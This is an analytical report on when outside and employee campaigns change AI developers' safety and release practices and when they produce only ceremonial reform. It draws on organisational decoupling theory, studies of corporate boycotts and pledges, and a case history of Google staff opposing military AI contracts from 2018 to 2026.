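# When outside campaigns change AI developers' safety practice and when they produce reform on paper

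## Real change and ceremonial reform: how to tell them apart

AI safety campaigns are organised attempts to change how the companies that build advanced AI models handle the dangers of their models. Current and former employees, charities, customers, investors, watchdog groups and street protesters have all run such campaigns since 2018, with demands ranging from dropping a single military contract to halting development altogether. Some campaigns changed what a company released, withheld or sold. Others produced a policy, a committee or a pledge, and it is hard to know when these are announced, and often long afterwards, whether anything else changed.

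### What a developer decides and what it publishes

An AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind decides what models to train, which tests to run on each one, how long to give the testers, whether to launch it, and for whom. A release decision is any choice to launch, delay, restrict, withdraw or restore a model or a feature. Release decisions cost money. A delay gives competitors extra weeks, and withdrawing a feature annoys the customers who were paying for it.

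Developers also publish documents about these choices. In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A model card, or system card, is the developer's report on one model's tests, limits and risks. Writing either document is much easier than postponing a launch. A company can write these documents or change its release decisions without doing the other.

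A concession is anything a targeted company does or promises that meets a campaign's demand, fully or partly. A cancelled product and a blog post both count as concessions, so the number of concessions is a poor measure of what a campaign achieved.

### Who applies the pressure

Researchers use "private politics" to mean attempts to change a company's conduct by pressing the company directly instead of going through government. Insider mobilisation is collective pressure by the company's current employees, and outsider mobilisation is pressure by people who don't work there. E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?*, drawing on the management scholars Briscoe and Gupta, places activists on a spectrum by how much they know about their target and how much they depend on it for resources. An engineer at an AI developer knows whether safety testers got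 the two weeks they were promised, but depends on the company for her salary. An outside charity has neither that knowledge nor that dependence.

Several groups fall between those ends. Former staff keep their knowledge of the company, though it becomes more outdated with every new model. They no longer need the salary, but some still hold shares. Investors depend on the company's success but don't see its test results. Customers know how the product behaves and can usually stop using it.

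Insiders can have an effect without signing petitions. *Catalyzing action on social and environmental challenges* (Heucher, Alt and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on employees who pursue social aims within their workplaces, and describes how they take small, local steps in the hope of a wider result. A tester at an AI developer who rewrites a launch checklist would fit that description.

A group's demands probably depend on what it can see. People who cannot watch a developer's internal testing have good reason to demand something visible, such as a published policy, but visible things are also the easiest for a company to supply without changing the work behind them.

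### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Protest campaigns play no part in the classic account of reform on paper, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). In it, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan asked why organisations have so much formal structure when it seemed to do so little to coordinate their work. The usual theory held that organisations have departments, programmes and written procedures because complicated work needs coordinating. Yet researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody had carried out, and inspection systems too vague to control anything.

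Meyer and Rowan begin with modern society's settled ideas about what a responsible hospital, school or firm looks like. People expect it to have a personnel department and a safety programme, for example. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted whatever the evidence on results. An organisation without the expected structures looks negligent, while one that adopts them gains legitimacy, meaning that others accept it as proper and competent. Legitimacy brings money, recruits and protection from awkward questions. Meyer and Rowan's examples include No Smoking signs, which protect a firm from the charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them, and economic analyses that help reassure investors even if nobody reads them.

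The expected structures suit a general picture of the organisation, but its work consists of particular cases, so following the general rule in each one can be slow, expensive or silly. Meyer and Rowan considered four solutions and thought each was only partial. The organisation can refuse the structures and lose the support that comes with them. It can obey them rigidly and cut itself off from the outside world. It can admit openly that its rules do not fit its work, which destroys the legitimacy it wanted. Or it can promise reform, and so concede that its present arrangements are not good enough.

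They argued that the stable solution is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the structure but does not make the work follow it. Managers hand the work to professionals and do not look closely. They state goals vaguely or replace a hard goal with an easier one, as when hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them. Data on results disappear from view. The arrangement survives because people assume that others are acting in good faith, and because the organisation keeps inspection to a minimum or turns it into a ritual. Boards, accreditors and government agencies help sustain it because they often accept credentials at face value, since checking would be tiresome and might be embarrassing.

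Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They also declined to judge whether loosely coupled organisations serve society worse than tightly run ones.

The argument applies most strongly where results are hard to appraise. Meyer and Rowan noted that customers can inspect a car but cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. An AI developer seems to be in both situations. A programmer finds out within the hour whether a model writes good code, but has almost no way to find out whether the developer tested it properly for dangerous capabilities. If Meyer and Rowan are right, the developer would control the product closely and the safety procedures around it much more loosely. This is an inference from their theory, not a finding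 about any particular company.

Ordinary corporations under outside pressure sometimes reform only on paper. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac studied large American companies over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders wanted proof that firms could keep their managers in check. One accepted proof was a programme to buy back the company's own shares. They found that some firms bought the shares, while others adopted the programme and left it largely symbolic. They could measure this gap because share purchases leave a clear trace in a firm's accounts, but few safety promises can be checked so easily.

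A gap between policy and practice does not prove deceit either. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms facing identical pressures departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. In firms without company-wide coordination, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge from many local responses.

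A ceremonial reform is a policy, committee or pledge that an organisation adopts in response to pressure but that leaves the work it describes unchanged. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a reform can be ceremonial even if the executive in charge of it is sincere.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Scholars after Meyer and Rowan mostly studied organisations that adopt rules but do not follow them. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this policy-practice decoupling. They argued that scholars had neglected means-ends decoupling, a more common and more consequential problem in which an organisation follows its rule but the rule does little to achieve its intended goal. They expected organisations with this problem to develop increasingly complicated internal structures, reform themselves constantly, and divert money and staff from their main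 purpose.

In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofit organisations around San Francisco and asked whether they produced a strategic plan. Ninety-three had one or were writing their first. Some of these plans never affected anything, which is policy-practice decoupling. Other organisations planned routinely, but their planning was only loosely connected to the charity's purpose. Bromley and colleagues take a similar example from the accounting scholar Michael Power, in which the audit really happens, but a special committee deals with the auditors while the core work carries on alongside.

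The concept of a means-ends gap, unlike the older concept, requires an agreed end. One can check whether a developer published a system card without knowing what the card is for. To judge whether the card does any good, one has to pick a purpose, and the company may have published it to inform customers while campaigners wanted it to stop dangerous launches. Anyone who alleges means-ends decoupling should therefore state the goal and whose goal it is.

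A rule that began as ceremony can also come to govern practice. Studies of technology companies suggest that this change, called recoupling, depends heavily on particular employees. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes AI ethics staff who tried to connect their companies' stated values to the work and did not want to serve as "ceremonial props". *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes staff who reduce decoupling by putting into practice changes that their company had made only symbolically. Both studies concern ethics teams, and teams that test models for dangerous capabilities may have more or less leverage over a launch.

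### Why AI safety is prone to means-ends decoupling

The management scholar Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, asked when rules achieve their purpose in fields where outsiders struggle to see what people do and what results. He called such fields opaque and traced the opacity to three sources. Causal complexity means that many factors interact to produce an outcome, so nobody can say what a given rule contributed. Practice multiplicity means that organisations in the field work in many different ways, which makes them hard to compare. Behavioural invisibility means that outsiders cannot watch what people do.

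Wijen wrote about labels for products such as fair-trade coffee and sustainable timber, not about AI, but the description fits AI rather well. If a developer tests a model for its ability to help someone build a weapon, and no attack follows, we cannot tell whether the tests prevented one. Developers also choose different tests and different thresholds for alarm. Most of the work happens inside the company, on models that outsiders cannot yet use.

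Wijen argues that to stop companies from merely pretending to comply, the people who write a standard need concrete, uniform rules, strict monitoring with penalties, and a set of "best practices" for everyone to copy. But complicated problems that vary from place to place call for judgement and flexibility, which rigid rules crowd out. Wijen gives the example of the Fairtrade ban on child labour, which is clear and easy for an inspector to check. Critics of the scheme reported that many small farmers said enforcing the ban risked cutting family income and with it the children's chances of going to school. Reducing policy-practice decoupling can therefore make means-ends decoupling worse. The reverse is also true, because looser rules that leave room for good judgement also leave room for cheating.

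A campaign can demand that an AI company run twelve named tests at least ten days before every launch. Anyone with access to the records could verify compliance, but all twelve tests might miss the danger that matters. The campaign can instead demand that the company release no system until it is acceptably safe. That demand aims at the right thing, but the company can claim to have met it at any time.

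Wijen thought better design could reduce the trade-off but not remove it. He suggested that rule-makers trace a rule's side effects before setting it, select and train adopters who share the goal, and combine a few universal principles with versions fitted to local conditions. He acknowledged that research had not settled whether sustainability standards work. Because his argument is conceptual and he illustrates it without testing it, it is better used as a warning about what to look for than as a law.

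### Five questions to ask of a campaign

A campaign may have contributed nothing to a real and useful change that followed it. Giugni and Bosi, in *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment*, call the link between a movement's activities and later changes the main challenge for researchers in this area. A European Civic Forum discussion paper on civil society (2023) gives two reasons why the link is hard to establish. Many actors try to influence the same policy, so it is difficult to say which of them produced a given response or whether the policy would have come anyway. The verdict may also depend on whether one looks at the short or long term.

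Investigators can't observe what a company would have done without the campaign, so they have to use indirect evidence. They can check whether the company had planned the change before the campaign began, whether rivals that faced no campaign made the same change, and whether a new law or a big customer also demanded it. They can also use testimony from people who were present when the decision was made. Scholars have used similar methods to measure the effects of campaigns in other industries.

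Five questions follow from all this.

1. What did the campaign demand? The exact wording matters, because a company can answer a demand to stop with an offer to consult.
2. What did the company do that cost it time, money or a launch? Cost is the best quick sign that a promise has reached the work. It is only a sign, since a company can spend a great deal on a useless procedure.
3. Would the company have done it anyway?
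4. Did the change last? A pledge that holds until the first close race with a competitor has met no real test before then.
5. Could outsiders check? If they could not, the honest verdict on a promise is often "unknown", which is different from "broken".

Some evidence is available before a promise is first tested. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes that graders estimate how likely a company is to comply by asking who is responsible for carrying out the framework, whether the company rewards staff for following it and penalizes them for ignoring it, and whether the company monitors itself, for instance through drills and protected channels for whistleblowers. Good marks on these points make compliance more likely but do not show that it occurred. They also bear mainly on policy-practice decoupling, the gap between what a company promises and what it does, because a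 company can reward staff for carrying out tests that are the wrong ones.

### One promise, four outcomes: an invented example

In this invented example, Tarn, a mid-sized AI developer, has just launched a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A charity publishes an open letter, and sixty of Tarn's employees sign it. Six weeks later, Tarn posts a one-page policy saying that before each release, its safety team will test the model for this danger and report to the chief executive.

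Suppose first that the policy changes what Tarn does. The team tests the next model and finds that it gives usable help with a difficult laboratory step. Tarn delays the launch by five weeks, retrains the model, and lets an outside laboratory repeat the tests and publish the results. It does the same for the two models after that. This is real change, and the campaign very probably caused it, because schedules from before the letter included no time for such testing, no law required it, and no customer had asked for it.

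Now suppose that a rival announces a launch and Tarn's head of product brings the date forward. The safety team gets the model two days before release and files its report nine days after. The policy stays on the website. This is policy-practice decoupling, possibly without anyone lying. The people who wrote the policy may have meant it, and whoever moved the date may have been thinking about something else. Outsiders would learn of it only from a leak or from dates carelessly left in a system card.

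In another version, the team runs every test on time for every release, and an auditor confirms it. The tests are two hundred multiple-choice questions from textbooks. They do little to measure whether the model can coach a patient amateur through a long conversation, which was the danger the letter described. Tarn has used staff time and computing power and kept its word exactly. If the goal is to keep that kind of help away from amateurs, this is means-ends decoupling, and it is harder to catch than the late report because the records are in order.

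Last, suppose that events run as in the version with the five-week delay, except that Tarn's board had approved and paid for the testing programme four months before the letter, because a large hospital customer insisted on it. The change is as real as before, but the campaign did not cause it. The campaign would still deserve credit for the publication of the results if Tarn had meant to keep them private and published them only because of the letter.

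The page on Tarn's website is identical in all four versions, and the verdict on any of them can change over time. In the version with the late report, suppose a new head of testing arrives eighteen months later, finds the forgotten page and takes it to the chief executive. She refuses to sign off the next model until her team has had its time to test it, and the launch slips by three weeks. An observer who stopped watching after the first year would have correctly recorded a ceremonial reform but missed the later recoupling.

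## What studies of campaigns in other industries found

Sociologists and management scholars have studied campaigns against companies for decades, and they can now compare hundreds at a time. Some examine whether companies responded to outside pressure, while others examine whether companies kept promises they had already made. Few studies follow a large number of campaigns from the first protest through to practices inside the company, so judging a campaign's effect usually requires combining the two kinds of evidence.

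### What a protest costs its target

Outsiders have no vote in a company's decisions, but they can worry the investors whose opinion its managers care about. Share prices give a rough measure of that worry. Analysts estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, use that to predict the shares' return around the date of a protest, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. They call the difference the abnormal return.

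Between 1962 and 1990, the *New York Times* reported 342 protests against listed American companies with usable share-price records. Labour grievances were the most common subject, followed by nuclear safety. From twenty days before a protest to five days after, the targets' shares returned on average about 1 percent less than predicted. Over the two days ending on the day of the protest, the shortfall was about a quarter of 1 percent.

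The 1 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because share prices also move when a company reports earnings, lays off staff or gets sued. Excluding protests that coincided with such news leaves a sample of 274 and reduces the loss over the longer window to 0.4 percent, though the two-day loss hardly changes. Protests probably lower share prices, but only slightly for the average target.

Protests over labour issues were associated with share returns about 4 percentage points lower than protests over other matters, and for consumer issues the gap was about 5.5 points. Companies depend on workers and customers, so investors have reason to take their complaints seriously. Each extra paragraph in the newspaper's report was associated with a further loss of about a tenth of a point. The number of protesters, the number of organisations behind them and the presence of a boycott made no detectable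 difference. Companies that had received heavy press coverage in the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors already knew their faults. A fall in the share price shows how investors reacted, but it doesn't show what managers did about the complaint.

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) studied how managers of listed American companies responded to boycotts between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 targeted companies, 53 conceded to the boycotters' demands, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. That is about 37 percent, which is surprisingly high, but the sample contains only boycotts that national newspapers reported, so the success rate for all boycotts is surely lower.

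King found that companies conceded more often when the boycott got a lot of media attention and when their reputation had already been falling. An earlier decline in sales made no significant difference. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, describe a boycott that targeted the reputation of Heinz, whose StarKist tuna fleet was killing dolphins. The director of the group behind it wanted shoppers to associate a company that advertised itself as healthy and caring with the slaughter of dolphins. He did not claim that the boycott would reduce Heinz's revenue.

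Boycotts can still hurt a company through lost sales when customers have an easy substitute. In the three months after American conservatives began boycotting Bud Light in 2023 over a promotion with a transgender influencer, the beer's sales were about 28 percent lower than in the same months of earlier years. King (2011) distinguishes between disrupting a company's market and disrupting its public image through the media. The Bud Light boycott did both, though most boycotts damage only the company's image.

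That damage may also be declining. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research reported that King suspected campaigns against companies had become so frequent that each one got less attention, and that some targets might do better to wait. His data end in 2005, before social media made boycotts easier to start and to forget.

### Good works in place of concessions

Instead of giving in or fighting back, a company under attack can change the subject by publicizing its good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts. McDonnell and King looked for this response in 221 cases where a listed American company faced a boycott between 1990 and 2005. They counted the press releases each company issued about such work in the six months before the boycott and the six months after. They did the same for 221 companies that had faced no boycott but were similar in size, reputation and habits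 of self-promotion.

The boycotted companies went from an average of 2.4 such releases to 3.4, while the comparison companies issued slightly fewer than before. Relative to the comparison group, the boycotted companies' average rose by about half. None of the releases that followed a boycott mentioned it.

Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12 percent higher rate of companies announcing their good works. Companies that had advertised their good works before the boycott were the most likely to increase these announcements, probably because they already had staff who knew how to write them. Highly admired companies with a long record of good news reacted less, and McDonnell and King suspect that these companies felt protected.

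The companies issued more press releases than before, but each release was no more likely to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger. The releases therefore don't show whether the companies were doing more good or only talking about it more. Media coverage makes a concession more likely, but it also leads companies to make more announcements, which a hurried observer could mistake for concessions. If an AI developer responded to a complaint about skipped safety tests by funding a university laboratory, the money might do some good, but the developer would still not have run the tests.

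### How pressure gets inside a company

The same protest can stop a project at one company and have little effect at another. In the 1980s, West Germany had a strong movement against genetic engineering just as its drug companies were deciding whether to use the technology. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) compared six of these companies and found that the movement's effect depended on their internal politics. Public opposition made biotechnology look like an uncertain investment and weakened the managers who championed it. Where senior people were already divided, those with doubts could use the protests to argue against the technology.

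Weber and colleagues could trace how the influence worked, but six companies were too few to estimate how often it works. Their account suggests that looking only for concessions will miss some of a campaign's effects. A manager who loses a budget fight because of a protest will not announce it, and the protesters may never learn that they had an effect.

Employees can also press their own companies to change. During the 1990s, gay and lesbian employee groups at large American companies asked for their partners to receive the same health insurance and other benefits as married colleagues' spouses. *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (Briscoe and Safford, 2008) tracked the spread of these benefits from 1990 to 2005 through the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. It found that employee activism helped to win them. Other companies followed when a company known for resisting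 activists adopted the benefits, because its decision made them look like ordinary business. If the company was known for giving in to activists, others could dismiss it as a special case. The title refers to Richard Nixon, whose reputation as an anti-communist allowed him to open relations with communist China.

Partner benefits were an unusually favourable demand for campaigners because they cost little and an employee could check whether she had them by trying to enrol her partner. AI ethics staff at technology companies want changes that are harder to verify and cost more. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes these staff as "ethics entrepreneurs" who have to persuade colleagues one at a time because they have no authority to order a change.

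The study is based on 25 interviews, most of them with current or former ethics staff. Their colleagues were mostly friendly and agreed with them in principle, but trouble started when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and the money, and they often called in the ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model, when any serious change meant a delay. Advice given at the design stage was much more likely to be followed.

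Targets were another obstacle. Product teams were accountable for revenue or user numbers, and the ethics staff struggled to express harm in those terms. One intern's job was to find evidence that the harms of his company's platform would cost it more than restraint would, but he found none while he was there. His team also had three bosses in three months, and each such reorganisation can destroy the personal relationships that ethics staff depend on.

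One interviewee improvised by avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and telling teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Another left his company because he realised that if a serious problem surfaced close to a launch, he would have to blow the whistle without any protection.

The interviewer approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice. Frustrated staff may have been more willing to talk, but the people with the worst stories may have been the least free to tell them. The companies are anonymous, so nobody can check the accounts against launch records. Still, the interviews plausibly explain how a company can fail to follow a policy that many of its staff support.

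### Whether companies keep their promises

The best-known case of a failed promise comes from the American chemical industry. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association set up Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety principles for its members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members did. (This is Andrew King, not the King who studied boycotts.)

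In those years the programme had neither outside inspectors nor real penalties, and King and Lenox argued that this let poor performers join for its reputation. The emissions data don't show whether the programme's poor results came from policy-practice or means-ends decoupling. Members also differed from non-members before they joined, so it is hard to say that the programme itself slowed their progress on emissions, but it clearly did not make them improve faster than non-members.

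In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities that had promised the federal environmental regulator that they would police themselves. Facilities kept the promise more often when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less often when they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions.

A campaign is a kind of threat, so a promise that a company makes to end one may resemble the promises that Short and Toffel found least reliable. The comparison is loose, since charities can't impose fines as regulators can. A more hopeful reading is that campaigners should focus less on extracting the promise and more on who will monitor the company afterwards.

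Over the past decade or so, animal charities have persuaded many food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a stated year. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these charities, tracks the pledges, and according to its reports, companies have fulfilled roughly nine in ten of those whose deadline has passed. The charities are assessing their own campaign, largely from what companies tell them, so the figure deserves some caution. In the United States, only around two-fifths of laying hens were cage-free by 2024, far fewer than the American pledges for 2025 would have required. Several states had also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so the pledges can't explain all of that share.

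Even after allowing generously for overstatement in the reported results, the egg pledges did better than Responsible Care. Each pledge names a product and a deadline, so it is clear whether a company has complied, and the charities publish lists of companies that are late. Responsible Care asked members to manage their plants responsibly and for years let them judge their own compliance.

### Whether an empty promise can bind later

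*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), argues that even a vague promise can be useful. It defines aspirational talk as a company's statements about ideals that it does not yet live up to. Critics usually treat the gap between such talk and the company's conduct as hypocrisy, but the paper argues that the talk can help close the gap, because a public statement gives employees and critics something to hold managers to. If companies could announce only what they already did, they would have less reason to improve.

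Their argument is theoretical, and on its own it could be used to excuse almost any broken promise as an early stage of a kept one. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, provides evidence of how an empty commitment can become a real one, from a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a formal method for allocating its budget, mostly for show, and officials went on dividing the money as before. But the agency had to hire people trained to run the method, and these people believed in it. As they grew in number and rose in rank, the agency began to allocate money as its documents described.

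*The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes an American elementary school where teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked, despite official accountability standards. A new principal began to enforce the standards. Over two years of observation, Hallett saw the teachers become disoriented and turn against her. This was recoupling, meaning that practice was brought back in line with official policy, but he describes turmoil rather than an improvement in teaching.

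*A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, which covers about 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009, proposes that repeated targeting makes firms more receptive to activists over time. In this account, firms first respond defensively, for example by creating a board committee on social responsibility or publishing a social report, and those arrangements then make the next challenge harder to dismiss. The study measured receptivity largely by how firms responded to shareholder proposals on social issues, and a firm can become more receptive to such proposals without changing much else.

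These studies show that reforms adopted for show can later change practice. They don't show how often this happens, because Tilcsik and Hallett each studied a place where it had, and researchers are unlikely to spend years studying a committee that stays inactive. Responsible Care is a better guide to the ordinary case because King and Lenox compared members with non-members across an industry. They found that members' early promise did not lead to faster progress during the years studied.

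The technology interviews also suggest why Tilcsik's mechanism might stall. The agency he studied hired believers, who stayed long enough to take charge. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes companies that hired believers but gave them no authority over launches, moved them from team to team and wore some of them out. A few interviewees, however, reported a compulsory assessment at the start of development that sent sensitive products to a review committee. Such a procedure can stay in place after the person who fought for it leaves.

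### What to look for among AI developers

AI developers differ from the companies in these studies in ways that affect the predictions. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the campaigns of 2024 and 2025, so a protest could not move their share price. Their researchers have scarce skills and can quickly find work with a competitor, which probably gives them more leverage than the staff of a chemical plant or a restaurant chain.

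Outsiders also have much less to measure at AI developers. King and Lenox could use emissions that American law required plants to report, and companies that buy eggs have invoices. No comparable public record shows how long a safety team had with a model or what it asked the company to change. AI developers also change quickly. The believers in Tilcsik's study had years to rise through their agency, but in that time an AI developer can release several generations of models and reorganise its safety team more than once.

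With those differences in mind, the research suggests six conditions that the AI cases can support or contradict.

1. Companies should concede more often when a campaign gets sustained press coverage and their reputation is already slipping. A costly concession by a well-regarded developer that nobody was writing about would count against this.
2. A campaign should get further where somebody with power over the launch already has doubts. Testimony, leaked messages or resignations may show whether such a person existed before the campaign began.
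3. Heavily covered campaigns should also produce good works that don't answer the demand. For each announcement, the test is whether it would satisfy the people who were complaining.
4. Promises with a date and a result that outsiders can check should survive better than promises to act responsibly. If vague AI pledges turn out to last just as well, the lesson from eggs and chemicals doesn't transfer.
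5. A promise made to end an immediate crisis should weaken once the crisis passes, unless a regulator, an auditor or a persistent campaign group keeps watching.
6. A ceremonial policy should come to govern practice only if the people hired to run it gain authority over releases and stay long enough to use it. A safety committee with no budget and a new head every year would be a poor candidate.

Briscoe and Safford's finding about unlikely adopters is harder to test in AI because there are so few leading developers. If the developer most hostile to safety campaigners adopted a practice and the others followed, that would fit the finding, but it would be difficult to rule out that they were all responding to the same new law or frightening incident.

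## Google staff against military AI, 2018 to 2026

Google employees have organised against their company's military work since 2018, longer than the staff of any other AI developer. That year they persuaded Google to give up a Pentagon contract. In April 2026 they sent a letter asking it to refuse another, and Google signed the contract the same day. Sundar Pichai was chief executive and the Pentagon was the customer both times, which makes it easier to see what else had changed.

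### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones, as part of how the military chose targets. Google supplied some of the software, but said the system only flagged images for human analysts and called the use "non-offensive". Many employees first heard of the contract from colleagues or the press in early 2018, and they did not accept Google's description.

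Google staff petitioned Pichai to cancel the company's part in Maven and to adopt, publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Press reports at the time counted about 4,000 signatures, nearly 5 percent of the workforce, and about a dozen resignations. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that management refused at first and gave way as the revolt grew. In early June 2018, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

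The campaign very probably caused Google to leave the contract. No law required it to, Amazon and Microsoft went on selling to the military, and Google's managers had defended the contract that spring, though some were already nervous about it. In emails that the *New York Times* obtained, Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist at Google's cloud business, had urged colleagues months before the petition not to mention AI when they announced the deal, because she expected the press to seize on it.

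The concession was real but cost Google fairly little. Leaked emails put the contract's initial value at between $9 million and $15 million, though Google's sales staff hoped it would grow much larger. Google also let the contract run its course rather than breaking it. Employees who wanted Google out of the programme got their wish, but anyone who hoped to keep AI out of drone targeting did not, because the Pentagon carried on with Maven using other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir.

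### A narrower promise than staff had asked for

The second demand, for a policy, led Google to publish seven AI Principles and a list of four applications it would not pursue on 7 June 2018, about a week after the news about Maven. Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

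Staff had asked for a ban on warfare technology, which covers much more than weapons. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The phrase "principal purpose" narrowed the rule further, since a cloud-computing service or a chatbot has no single principal purpose. If Maven was non-offensive, as Google described it, the new rule might have allowed it.

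The rule still seems to have cost Google potential business at first. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The missing certifications make it harder to tell how much the principles mattered, because a company that expects to lose a bid has an incentive to cite principle when it withdraws.

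Google was seeking Pentagon business again by 2021. In December 2022 it won a share of JEDI's successor, a $9 billion cloud contract, according to The Next Web. None of this plainly broke the weapons pledge, because Google was selling general computing services. Outsiders could not find out what the military did with those services, so it is unknown whether Google kept its promise in those years. The petitioners wanted the company to stay out of war. Measured against that goal, the case looks like means-ends decoupling, because Google could fully comply with its rule while its military business grew.

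### Dismissals over Nimbus

The next large campaign opposed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the project supplies Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools. On 16 April 2024, employees staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people.

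Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more over the following week. No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the protests, counted about 50 in all and said that some had only been standing nearby. Google said it had confirmed that each took part in disrupting the office. Pichai told staff in a memo that work was not the place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics, and the contract continued.

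Google responded more harshly in 2024 partly because the protesters' tactics were harsher; the 2018 petitioners had not occupied anyone's office. But the company had begun to tighten control over staff well before Nimbus. In November 2019 it dismissed four employees who had been active in workplace campaigns, saying they had broken its data-security rules, which they denied. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven (not the reporter of the same surname), told *Fortune* that Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. She believes it did so because of its experience with Maven.

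### Google drops the pledge

Google's weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months. In February 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that Google had removed the entire passage listing the applications it would not pursue. The change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration (Fortune, 2025).

In *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the revision, two Google executives justified it by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies ought to win. The post does not mention weapons or the promise Google had just withdrawn. Google said that, in place of the list, it would judge each piece of work by "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international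 law and human rights.

In 2018 Google used almost the same balancing test, but it also had a list of applications it ruled out, which included weapons, however large the benefits. After the revision, Google could approve a weapons project if its own staff judged the benefits large enough, and an outsider would find it nearly impossible to show that such a judgement broke the rule. A later published copy of the original list included a note that it "may evolve", so Google had reserved the right to change it, but employees who took the 2018 document as a settlement are very unlikely to have expected Google to remove the list entirely.

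Senator Markey's office complained that the new language was vague. A year later, Google (2026) reported that its AI Principles still guided its work, which was true of the revised principles.

### The classified contract of 2026

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for its staff that runs on Google's Gemini models. In March 2026 Google gave the Pentagon's three million personnel access, only on unclassified networks, to Gemini agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Talks about classified networks were already under way.

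On Monday 27 April, more than 560 employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse. The number of signatories passed 600 within a day or so and later reached about a thousand. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* reports that the early signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. They objected to lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but they asked Google to turn down all classified work because harmful uses might otherwise happen "without our knowledge". The demand was well chosen because anyone could see whether Google signed, whereas nobody at Google could check a promise about how the Pentagon would use Gemini on a classified network.

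Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It amended an existing contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon can now use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported. The contract addresses the two uses staff feared most. It states that the technology "is not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, and that it "should not be used for" either purpose. Legal experts told Nolan that these phrases place no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the contract as obliging Google to remove its own technical safeguards if they blocked a lawful use the government wanted.

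Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. The company had pulled out of a Pentagon drone-swarm contest, The Next Web reports. But it did not change the classified deal to meet the letter's demand.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to stop the agreement. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he drafted limits and oversight rules for government contracts, took them to lunch with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and finally messaged the chief executive directly. He says that senior managers had assured staff that Google would not give in, and that nobody evaluated his proposal. Dean had publicly taken a position close to the protesters' by signing a legal brief in support of Anthropic, a rival developer in dispute with the Pentagon, but Turner criticises him for not taking the larger step of opposing his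 own employer's contract.

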